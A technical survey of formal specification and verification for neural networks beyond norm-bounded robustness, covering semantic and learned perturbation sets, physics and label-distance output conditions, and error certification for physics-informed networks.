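# Specifications for machine learning models beyond norm-bounded perturbations

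## The 2019 post and what a norm-bounded specification says

In machine learning, a specification is a statement of what a model must do for every input in a given set, precise enough for a mathematical proof. The idea comes from engineering, where chip designers routinely write down the properties a circuit must have and then prove that the design has them. This is harder with neural networks because nobody writes their rules line by line. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the network does well on examples, and developers then check its average accuracy on other examples they held back. A good average can hide rare and serious failures. The most studied of these is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet the network gets it wrong. The most studied specification rules out such cases by requiring the network's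 answer to stay the same everywhere within a small fixed distance of a given input. Researchers call it norm-bounded because a norm measures the distance.

Much of what people want from a model does not have that form. On 28 March 2019, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked the field to look beyond it. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham, Uesato and Gowal, 2019) described the work of DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. DeepMind's site now uses that title, but the post first appeared as "Towards Robust and Verified AI: Specification Testing, Robust Training, and Formal Verification", the title given in a news article from the same week, MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*.

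Kohli and colleagues define a bug as a programmer would, as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, meaning the functionality that the system's makers intended. A network can therefore do well on all its held-out data and still have many bugs, because the data only sample the intended behaviour. The post sets three technical challenges. The first is to search efficiently for inputs on which the model breaks a specification, rather than rely on random tests to find them. The second is to change the learning algorithm so that the model meets a list of specifications as well as fitting the data. The third is to prove formally that no input in a given set breaks the specification.

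Part of the case for directed testing came from tests in simulated environments. DeepMind's agents for a 3D navigation task matched human performance on average, but a deliberate search for mazes in which they failed to find the goal turned up surprisingly simple ones. In related work on agents, the same kind of search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

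### Input sets and output conditions

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, give the exact form of a specification. Let f be the network, S the set of inputs that matter, and F a function of an input and its output that is positive whenever something has gone wrong. The specification is then:

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.

S is the input set, and the inequality is the output condition. In a norm-bounded specification, S is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of an input x₀. Distance is usually measured by the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image S contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε. A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The output condition therefore applies to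 each wrong label, with F equal to that label's score minus the true label's score.

The 2019 post illustrates a violation with a photograph of a sloth and a second picture that differs from it by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. The network labels the first a three-toed sloth and the second a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. The second picture lies in the ball of radius 0.0078 around the first, and F is positive there.

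The specification only extends the label a person gave x₀ to neighbouring images, without describing what a sloth looks like. Each labelled image has its own specification, and none of them covers an input far from every labelled image.

The general form covers much more than norm-bounded perturbations. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network whose single output should increase with its inputs. There S is the set of all inputs at least as large as x₀ in every coordinate, with no radius limiting their distance from x₀, and the output condition is that f(x) must be at least f(x₀).

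Given S and F, one can search for a violation by gradient ascent, which is called falsification. The search starts at a point in S, follows the gradient of F uphill in small steps, and returns to the nearest point of S whenever a step leaves it. If it reaches a point where F is positive, the model breaks the specification there. Failing to find such a point proves nothing, since the search may have stopped at a local maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. With ε = 0.1, a search of 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no version of the image that the network misclassified, but an exhaustive search found one that it classified as a two.

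Verification means trying to prove that no such point exists. One way is to find the largest value that F takes anywhere in S and check that it is not positive. Finding that maximum exactly is NP-hard, and exact solvers can need exponential time. Dvijotham and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the maximum. They relax the equations that tie each layer of the network to the next and add a penalty for violating them. Any set of penalty weights yields a valid upper bound, and an optimiser searches for the weights that give the lowest one. If the bound is below zero, the specification holds. If it is above zero, the bound may be too loose to settle the question. Such a method is sound, meaning its proofs are always right, but incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true property. This trade-off is still the normal one, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives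 scaling to large networks as the reason.

### Interval bounds on a very small network

The bound of this kind that requires the least computation comes from interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues turned into a training method. An L∞ ball is a box, since every coordinate has a lowest and a highest value. The method passes the box through the network one layer at a time. At a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the centre μ of the box moves to Wμ + b, and its half-width r becomes |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign dropped. At a ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, applying the function to both ends of each interval is enough.

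Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

Suppose the margin h2 − h1, which is 0.5 at the input (0.5, 0.5), must stay positive when x1 and x2 can each move by up to 0.1. Then x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h2. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which proves that it stays positive for every allowed input.

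| Each input can move by | Interval for h1 | Interval for h2 | Interval for the margin | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0, 0.2] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.7] | 0.3 | true and proved |
| 0.2 | [0, 0.4] | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.3, 0.9] | 0.1 | true, proof fails |
| 0.3 | [0, 0.6] | [0, 1.1] | [−0.6, 1.1] | −0.1 | false |

At a radius of 0.2, the proof fails although the property is true. The calculation subtracts the highest h1, which needs x1 at 0.7, from the lowest h2, which needs both inputs at 0.3. No single input does both, but the calculation bounds each neuron separately and so doesn't account for their shared inputs. At a radius of 0.3, the property is false, and the input (0.8, 0.2) is a counterexample. The proof fails in both cases, so the interval bounds alone can't show whether the property is true.

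Tighter methods keep more of the connection between h1 and the inputs. A standard convex relaxation encloses an uncertain ReLU in a triangle, whose upper edge here is h1 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.2. Substituting that into the margin raises the lower bound from −0.3 to −0.1, which is still too low to prove the property. Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. Where x1 is below x2, h1 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Where x1 is at least x2, the margin simplifies to 2x2 − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. However, each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases.

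This combination of bounding and splitting, known as branch and bound, now works best. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the leading tools use graphics processors to propagate linear bounds, and split the cases that the bounds don't settle. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, though some of the specifications for it let only one pixel vary.

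Interval bounds are usually far too loose on a network trained in the ordinary way. Gowal and colleagues found that training can fix this. Their loss function adds a second term to the usual error, the error on the worst scores that the output box permits, and they gradually widen the box from zero during training. The network adapts until the crude bounds become nearly exact. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with each pixel free to move by 8/255, interval bounds alone put the worst-case error rate at no more than 68.44%. A solver that needs much more computation could only lower that to 67.96%. The best earlier result was 78.22%.

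An error rate of 67.96% means that only 32% of the images have a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that interval bound propagation has since become the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training provably robust networks. Yet the strongest model that Ladner and colleagues list for the same data and radius has a proof for only 35.49% of the images, and it classifies only 57.19% of the unperturbed images correctly. The share of images with a proof has therefore risen by about three and a half percentage points in eight years. This matters for anyone who hopes to verify richer properties, because even the simplest one is still this hard to verify at a radius most people would barely notice.

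### The four directions in the Outlook

The post's closing Outlook names four directions for research. One is to use AI for evaluation and verification, on the grounds that people will find it increasingly hard to design good tests by hand as models grow. The 2026 competition provides a partial example. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It placed second and settled only 56 fewer problems in the main track than the winner. AI did a good share of a verification researcher's job here, although Kohli and colleagues had described evaluation that adapts to the model under test.

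Another direction in the post is public tools with some standardisation, and the field has largely followed it. The competition has run every year since 2020 and has used common file formats for networks and specifications since 2021. Its organisers have now also published the evaluation platform. The first version of the specification format, VNN-LIB, could not express a property that compares several runs of the same network. Version 2.0, which came out in 2026, can, and it also allows nonlinear operations. Every benchmark in the main track now has a version in the new format.

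The remaining two directions concern what to verify. Kohli and colleagues call for "broadening the scope of adversarial examples". They observe that most work had dealt with small perturbations, typically of images, and credit it with providing an excellent testbed. Small perturbations are convenient for this purpose because one number, ε, defines the input set for any image, and nobody has to judge case by case whether the label should still apply.

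The ball poorly represents the changes a model will meet. A passing cloud or a small turn of the camera can change a large share of the pixels by far more than 8/255 without changing the object, and the resulting pictures lie outside the ball. Enlarging the ball does not help. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniform grey picture, so a network that met the specification for both a sloth image and a race car image would have to give the grey picture both labels. Even at much smaller radii, the ball includes images whose correct label has changed, and meeting the specification would mean misclassifying them.

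The post calls instead for specifications of "properties directly relevant in the real world" and says that the group had begun to explore some. It cites a paper by Qin and colleagues for going beyond robustness. The Outlook names no particular property. The most concrete candidate in the post, consistency with physical laws, appears in the section on training as something the group wanted future networks to learn.

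The last direction, learning specifications, drops an assumption behind all the others, that somebody can supply S and F. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is often "difficult to precisely state". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) had already raised this problem, using the example of the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. There is no formula over pixel values for "human", so there is no obvious choice of F. A norm-bounded specification avoids the difficulty by taking the correct answer from a labelled example, which only works close to that example. Kohli and colleagues propose systems that start from partial human specifications and learn further ones from evaluative feedback, meaning people's judgements of what the system does. They consider this necessary for agents that act in unstructured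 environments, but offer no method for it. A learned specification can itself be wrong, and then a proof that a model satisfies it does not show that the model behaves correctly.

There are three ways to go beyond the norm ball. One can still require a constant label but change the input set S, so that it contains rotated or darkened versions of an image instead of everything within ε. One can change the output condition, so that F measures, for example, the violation of a physical law or the harm a wrong label later causes. When nobody can write down S or F, one can try to learn the specification from data or human feedback.

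## Input sets defined by meaning: semantic and learned perturbations

In practice, a norm ball can include images whose correct label differs from the original image's. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports this fault in a published certificate.

The certificate was for a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. Its developers had proved that for 87% of the test images, the network gives the correct label even when every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues searched within that limit for images of a different digit. Their program took a test image, found a similar training image with another label, and moved each pixel towards it by at most 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using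 an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people labelled the results. For 88% of the hand-made images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

On the 100 automated examples, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the network kept its answer fixed across the ball as the specification required, but that answer was wrong for many of these images.

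Training for robustness made this worse. Among the automatically generated examples where a change of up to 0.3 altered the human label, an ordinary network matched the new label on 33%, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size matched it on none.

A radius smaller than 0.4, which is more than twelve times the 8/255 common for colour photographs, would exclude harmful changes but also harmless ones. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with faint noise all over it and one with a pineapple in place of the bird. Both are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance, so any radius that includes the noisy version also includes the one with the pineapple.

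Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned if, for any image, every image of the same class is closer to it than every image of another class. With such a distance, one could store a single labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example has the right class, so this procedure would be a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

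The lemma concerns only a single distance that works for every image and every possible change. Describing one kind of change, such as rotation, is much easier, and most later work does this.

### Changes with a formula

A semantic perturbation is a change described by meaningful parameters, such as an angle or a brightness level, that should not change the correct answer. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents Semantify-NN, a method that writes the change as a function g of the image and a few parameters, and places g in front of the classifier f. With the image x₀ fixed, f(g(x₀, parameters)) is a new network whose only inputs are the parameters. Its input set is a range of angles or brightness levels, which is a norm ball in one or two dimensions, so existing verifiers can handle it.

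For this to work, g must consist of operations that the verifier supports. A brightness shift b adds b to each pixel x and clips the result to [0, 1], which equals ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b − 1). Hue, saturation and lightness have similar forms. Whole-pixel shifts of an image don't need to be encoded this way, because there are finitely many and a program can test them all. Angles are continuous, so testing 30° and 30.00009° doesn't guarantee anything about the angles between them.

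In the small network from the previous section, suppose both inputs start at 0.5 and share a brightness shift b between −0.2 and 0.2. The shift cancels in x1 − x2, which stays at 0, and so h1 also stays at 0. Since h2 equals 0.5 + 2b, it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, which proves the property. Interval bounds over the ball of radius 0.2, which contains all these inputs, gave a lower bound on the margin of only −0.3.

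This gain depends on keeping track of b. A verifier that first computed separate intervals for x1 and x2 would lose the fact that they move together. Here the shift and the network's first layer are both linear, so a verifier can multiply them into a single layer before computing any bounds.

In that example the property held over the whole ball, but the proof was too loose to show it. In other cases the property holds for every input the perturbation can produce but fails elsewhere in the ball. If the light can only get brighter, by up to 0.3, the margin never falls below 0.5. But the ball of radius 0.3 also contains the input (0.8, 0.2), where the margin is −0.1, so even a perfect verifier could not prove the brightening property by verifying the whole ball.

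Mohapatra and colleagues compared their certificates with two simpler conversions, one that encloses the changed images in an ordinary norm ball and one that encloses them in a box with a separate width for each pixel. The table gives the average size of change that each method could prove harmless for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. The last column gives the average size at which a grid search found a misclassification.

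| Change | Norm ball | Box with separate widths | g before the classifier | The same, with the range split | Search finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees on the colour wheel) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 21 | 58 | 87 |
| Saturation (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

Across all the networks in the colour experiments, placing g before the classifier made the certificates about 40 to 110 times larger than those from the norm ball. Splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces raised this to roughly 45 to 570 times. Compared with the box, which is the fairer baseline, the final certificates were 19 to 243 times larger. For saturation and lightness, the certificates come close to the point where real errors begin, so a better verifier could gain little on these networks.

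Rotation is harder to certify because a wide range of angles can't be covered in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel weighted average of them, and averages of an image rotated through many angles can look like another class. They therefore certified half a degree at a time, dividing each half-degree into 100 parts that share most of the computation. For an MNIST network, they certified rotations of up to 46° on average, while a search found the first error at 51°. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the figures were about 11° and 31°.

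Someone still has to decide how much rotation or darkening leaves the label unchanged, but people can judge that by looking at pictures, which is hardly true of an L∞ radius. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) give evidence that the two kinds of certificate can also rank networks differently. They modelled haze by blending each pixel with a fixed colour, (1 − ε)x + εC, and verified two small networks that classify German speed-limit signs. For one sign, the norm-ball result was the same for both networks, with an error possible at a pixel change of 0.002, yet the first network withstood haze up to ε = 0.451 and the second only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network with the smaller norm-ball radius tolerated more haze. These are selected cases from 30 images, but they are enough to show that a norm-ball result cannot replace a haze result.

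At ε = 1, the far end of the parameter range in the haze experiments, the image is a single flat colour with no sign in it. Two larger networks assigned that blank image to one particular speed limit, so Paterson and colleagues found that signs of that class seemed almost immune to haze. A specification that included ε = 1 would have the same fault as the oversized MNIST ball, since it would require a definite answer for an image that has no correct one.

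### Changes learned from examples

No short formula describes falling snow or the movement of shadows across a room. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) learns the input set from pairs of images, each made up of an original and a changed version, using a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, its encoder receives both images and compresses the difference into a list of numbers called a latent code. The decoder receives the original image and the code and is trained to reproduce the changed image. A third part predicts which codes are likely from the original image alone.

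After training, the decoder serves as a generator g(z, x), which applies the change encoded by z to any image x. The learned perturbation set of x contains every image that g produces from x using codes z of norm at most ε, so the norm bound applies to the latent code rather than the pixels.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests for a learned perturbation set. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain a close approximation of each real changed image. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires that codes drawn at random produce the real changes with high enough probability. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder has both properties once its training loss is low enough, although they note that real networks may never reach the ideal limits in the theorems. The first property alone is easy to satisfy, because the set of all possible images has it. The second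 helps rule out sets made up mostly of irrelevant images, but it concerns averages, while verification depends on the worst image in the set.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of severe corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression. They trained one classifier directly on the corrupted photographs and another on the worst images that a gradient search could find in the learned set. At radius 10.2, which covers the codes of about three quarters of the real corruptions, the second classifier had 55.6% accuracy under attack and the first had 17.8%. A network trained for robustness to small pixel changes in the L∞ norm had 23.6%. The classifier trained on the learned set also did better on three kinds of corruption absent from the training of both the generator and the classifier, with 89.9% accuracy against 85.0%. In that test, no attacker chose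 the images.

The 55.6% comes from falsification, so a stronger search might lower it. To get guarantees, Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, which classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of an image and takes the majority answer. The guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error for each image. Their best smoothed classifier had certificates for 39.4% of the test images at radius 3.9 and for none at 10.2. Motion blur and JPEG compression have short codes, but snow, frost and fog mostly lie beyond radius 5, so the certificates don't cover most of the weather corruptions, which were much of the reason for learning the set.

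### Proofs over a generator's images

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the statistical guarantee with a proof. They joined a generator like Wong and Kolter's to the classifier and verified the two as one network, much as Semantify-NN joins a formula to the classifier. This was difficult because the generator's last layer uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and most verifiers at the time handled only functions made of straight pieces.

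The method first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines and runs an ordinary verifier on the result. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the method checks whether it is consistent with the true sigmoids. If it is, the counterexample is a real failure. If not, the method adds bounds with one bend each that exclude the false counterexample, then runs the verifier again. The method adds detail only where a false counterexample has appeared, which keeps the problem small. This matters because an MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072.

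Wu and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof. The size of the input set, δ, is how many standard deviations the latent code can be from the generator's average change. For brightness on MNIST, they proved 99 images robust at δ = 0.1 and 89 at δ = 0.5. For shear, which slants the digit, the count fell from 76 at 0.1 to 4 at 0.2 and 0 at 0.5. For fog on CIFAR-10, it fell from 84 to 64 to 11 at the same three values. In a separate test on 500 sheared digits at δ = 0.1, training on the generator's images raised the share proved robust from 62.4% for an ordinary network to 86.6%.

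These sets are small. The generators have eight latent variables, and a code drawn from the normal distribution that the generator assumes has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having all eight within 0.5 of the centre. Even the proofs for the largest sets therefore cover only changes near the average one. The networks were also tiny. The MNIST classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 classifier had two convolutional layers with three filters each.

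Even if these methods scale better in future, their proofs will cover only the images that the generator can make, and a real foggy photograph is usually not one of them. The necessary subset property requires only that the set contain something similar. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment, the average squared error between a real corrupted image and its approximation in the set was 0.005 per pixel, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.07, or 18/255. Extending a proof from the approximation to the photograph would require verifying a norm ball of at least that radius around every generated image. That radius is more than twice the 8/255 at which proofs already fail for most CIFAR-10 images.

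A generator can also make images that it shouldn't. When Wong and Kolter trained one on indoor scenes under 25 kinds of lighting, the attacks at the full radius began to cast dark shadows that hid the objects. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this defence of the method. The defence works for images that don't belong in the set, but not for real conditions that the generator leaves out, because those never appear as counterexamples and the proof succeeds without them. Finding those conditions requires new data from the place where the system will operate. Wu and colleagues accept that the specification may not match reality, and want people to check the generator's changes as well as the counterexamples.

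### Work in 2025 and 2026

The technical obstacle of 2022 is largely gone. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, now computes bounds for sigmoids and trigonometric functions and can split cases on general nonlinear functions. It can therefore handle a generator's sigmoid layer, or the sines and cosines in a rotation, without a special-purpose procedure. The new version of the specification format also lets a property declare several networks, so it can include a generator and a classifier separately. The competition's benchmarks include a 2023 benchmark on distribution shift.

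Researchers have also moved from classifiers towards systems that act. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides a learned latent space into convex regions and verifies a driving controller over each region, so the analysis does not depend on a single starting image. Its robustness tests add motion blur and changes in brightness, neither of which should alter the correct control action. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers combinations of geometric changes, and *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) extends the use of generated input changes beyond vision to networks that transmit messages.

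The range of changes and applications has clearly widened since 2022, but the size of the largest classifier that can now be verified behind a realistic generator is less certain. The largest network in the 2026 competition is over a thousand times the size of the largest classifier that Wu and colleagues verified. However, a proof for one varying pixel is little evidence that a network of that size could be verified against fog, which changes nearly all pixels at once.

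## Output conditions beyond a constant label: physics, label meaning and downstream error

A specification for rotated or foggy images changes the input set but still requires the label to stay constant. This treats every wrong label as equally bad, and it doesn't apply to models that predict quantities such as position and speed. The 2019 post cites a paper by Qin and colleagues as going beyond robustness. They point out that it is acceptable for a self-driving car's vision system to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They formulated three output conditions that depend on what the output means or is used for, and developed a method for proving that a model meets them.

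### Energy, label distance and sums

One condition comes from physics. A pendulum with friction only loses energy, so a network that predicts its next state from its current one should never predict a gain. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h and with angular velocity ω, the energy is E = mgh + ½ml²ω², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h′ and ω′ as the predicted values, the condition is:

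mgh′ + ½ml²ω′² ≤ mgh + ½ml²ω²

With m = l = 1 and g = 9.8, a pendulum at height −0.5 relative to its pivot with ω = 1 has energy −4.9 + 0.5 = −4.4. If the network predicts a height of −0.48 and an angular velocity of 0.95, the new energy is −4.70 + 0.45 = −4.25. Both errors look small, but the energy has risen by about 0.15. At the predicted height, the angular velocity could be at most 0.78 without the energy rising. In a simulation each prediction becomes the next input, so these energy gains can build up.

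The condition on labels starts from a distance d(i, j) between the true label i and each label j, with d(i, i) = 0. If P(j | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label j for image x, the expected distance must not exceed a threshold ε:

Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ ε

Suppose an image shows a cat, the distance from cat to dog is 0.1, the distance from cat to truck is 1, and the expected distance from cat must be at most ε = 0.23. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to cat, 0.5 to dog and 0.1 to truck, the expected distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15, so the output passes even though the top label is wrong. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 make the top label correct, but the output fails because the expected distance is 0.255.

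The remaining condition concerns a program that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. If N images show the digits i₁ to i_N, the expected size of the error in the total must be at most ε:

Σ |(j₁ − i₁) + … + (j_N − i_N)| · P(j₁ | x₁) · … · P(j_N | x_N) ≤ ε

The outer sum runs over every possible combination of readings j₁ to j_N. Reading a 9 as an 8 adds much less error than reading it as a 0, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

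### How a convex relaxation proves them

In the usual robustness specification, F is one label's score minus another's, which is linear in the network's outputs. The energy condition contains squares, and the label condition contains the softmax, P(j | x) = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ), which turns scores y into probabilities that each depend on every score. The digit condition multiplies several such probabilities. Earlier verifiers could enclose each neuron's activation function between straight lines, but they could not handle a nonlinear F that combines several outputs.

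Qin and colleagues therefore call a specification convex-relaxable if, given bounds on the inputs x and outputs y, an efficient procedure can construct a bounded convex set that contains every triple (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y). A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The verifier then maximises z over that set, with the network's ReLUs relaxed to triangles as before. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The maximum is an upper bound on F, so the specification holds if the maximum is below zero.

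Multiplying both sides of the label condition by the softmax's denominator gives Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0, where dⱼ is short for d(i, j). The verifier replaces each exp(yⱼ) with a new variable that can lie anywhere between the exponential curve and the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over the possible range of yⱼ. The gap between the curve and the line grows quickly as that range widens, so tight bounds on the scores matter a great deal. At the midpoint of the range, the new variable can be anything from 1.65 to 1.86 if the score lies between 0 and 1, and anything from 4.48 to 10.54 if it lies between 0 and 3.

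Squares work the same way. A quantity v between l and u satisfies v² ≤ (l + u)v − lu, so if ω lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the relaxation allows ω² to take any value from 1 to 1.04 at ω = 1. For a product of two different quantities a and b, the bounds give linear inequalities. For example, if l and k are the lower bounds of a and b, then (a − l)(b − k) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ ka + lb − lk. A further constraint links all the squares and products. It raised the share of pendulum states with a proof by at most 4.8 percentage points, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs.

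### What the 2019 experiments found

To see how much their verifier missed, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test examples proved to satisfy the specification with the share on which a gradient search found no violation. The true share that satisfies it lies between the two. For label distance on CIFAR-10, the gap was under 0.9 percentage points at every radius up to 6/255. For the sum of two MNIST digits, the main text reports a gap of under 1.5 points at a radius of 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255, but an appendix reports 4.2 and 19.9. For four digits, the appendix figures are 26.1 and 51.8. Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities make the relaxation loose.

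The pendulum has so few inputs that the proofs could be compared with an exhaustive search over 239,000 grid points. At a radius of 0.02, the search found no violation for 73.98% of the test states, and the verifier proved that there was none for 70.00%. At 0.06, the gap was 22.05 percentage points. The verifier was about ten times faster than the search.

The small gap for label distance partly reflects how lenient that condition was. The distances came from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and none exceeded 0.28, while the limit on expected distance, ε, was 0.23. The distance from cat to truck was 0.28, so a network could assign an image of a cat 80% probability of being a truck and 20% of being a cat, and still pass with an expected distance of 0.224. The distance between car and truck was zero. Qin and colleagues proved the condition for 93.5% of the images on a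 network that provably keeps a constant label on only 24.61% of them at a radius of 8/255. The radii may differ, but leniency probably explains much of the difference. WordNet distances also measure how closely two words are related, which has little to do with how much harm a self-driving car's mistake would cause.

The pendulum gives better evidence that such conditions are useful. Qin and colleagues trained two models, A with an added penalty for errors in energy and B without one. B was slightly more accurate on held-out single steps, with an average error of 0.054 against 0.072, so ordinary testing would have favoured it. But at a radius of 0.06, the verifier proved the energy condition for 64.16% of test states with A and only 34.53% with B. When each model then predicted 200 steps in a row, A stayed close to the true motion and came to rest hanging straight down, while B kept swinging.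 The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the energy penalty could have improved the long predictions even without verification.

The pendulum figures are not all consistent. Qin and colleagues say they measured the gaps on model A, but adding the 22.05-point gap to 64.16% would put the true share at radius 0.06 at 86.21%, above the 73.98% at radius 0.02. The share can't rise with the radius, because a larger ball can only make the condition harder to satisfy. The gaps would fit model B's figures.

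All these proofs kept the norm ball as the input set. Qin and colleagues say they would ideally have covered all "reasonable" inputs, but "defining this set is difficult in most applications", so they settled for inputs close to test examples. The norm ball is a poor fit even for the pendulum, whose possible states are easy to describe. The network receives the pendulum's angle θ as cos θ and sin θ. A ball that lets these two values vary independently contains positions off the circle, which a rigid pendulum can't reach, and leaves out every real state far from a test example.

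### Physics over a whole domain

The natural input set for a differential equation is the region of space and time in which someone wants a solution. A physics-informed neural network takes a time t and a position x and returns an approximate solution u(t, x). Training reduces the residual, which is what remains when one substitutes u into the equation. An exact solution has zero residual everywhere. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, the residual is ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x².

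*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), which shares two co-authors with the 2019 paper, introduces ∂-CROWN. This method computes linear bounds on the network's derivatives layer by layer, combines them using the same kind of inequalities for products, and repeatedly splits the region where the bounds are loosest. It bounds the residual over the entire domain and the errors in the starting and boundary values. The table gives the largest squared residuals.

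| Equation | 10,000 random points | 1,000,000 random points | Proved upper bound | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The diffusion–sorption equation can describe how contaminants spread through groundwater. The network appeared to solve it well when tested at ten thousand random points, but testing at a million revealed a very large error. The larger test was enough to find this failure, but only the proof rules out a much worse error between the tested points. The times were measured on a laptop, for networks with two inputs and at most 100 neurons per layer. Eiras and colleagues expect looser bounds for larger networks and for equations with higher derivatives.

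A bound on the residual is also not a bound on the error in u. The Allen–Cahn network has a squared residual of more than 10 somewhere in the domain, although its average solution error is only 0.0079. Ellinas, Nellikath and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks Approximating Differential Equations*, make the connection for ordinary differential equations with a known starting state. If the starting error is at most δ, the residual is at most ζ, and C limits how quickly the equation can drive two nearby states apart, a standard theorem bounds the error at time t by:

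δe^(Ct) + ζ(e^(Ct) − 1)/C

With C = 1, no starting error and a residual of at most 0.01, the bound is 0.017 at t = 1 but about 1.5 at t = 5. A small residual therefore does not guarantee a small error over long periods unless the equation has some other property that keeps errors from growing.

Work in 2026 has focused on this step from residual to solution. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to enclose the true solutions of nonlinear ordinary differential equations, including some solutions that become infinite in finite time. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) combines verified bounds on the residual, starting values and boundary values into a bound on the solution error, and also covers partial differential equations. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) adds lower bounds on the error, which limit how far an upper bound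 can exceed the true error.

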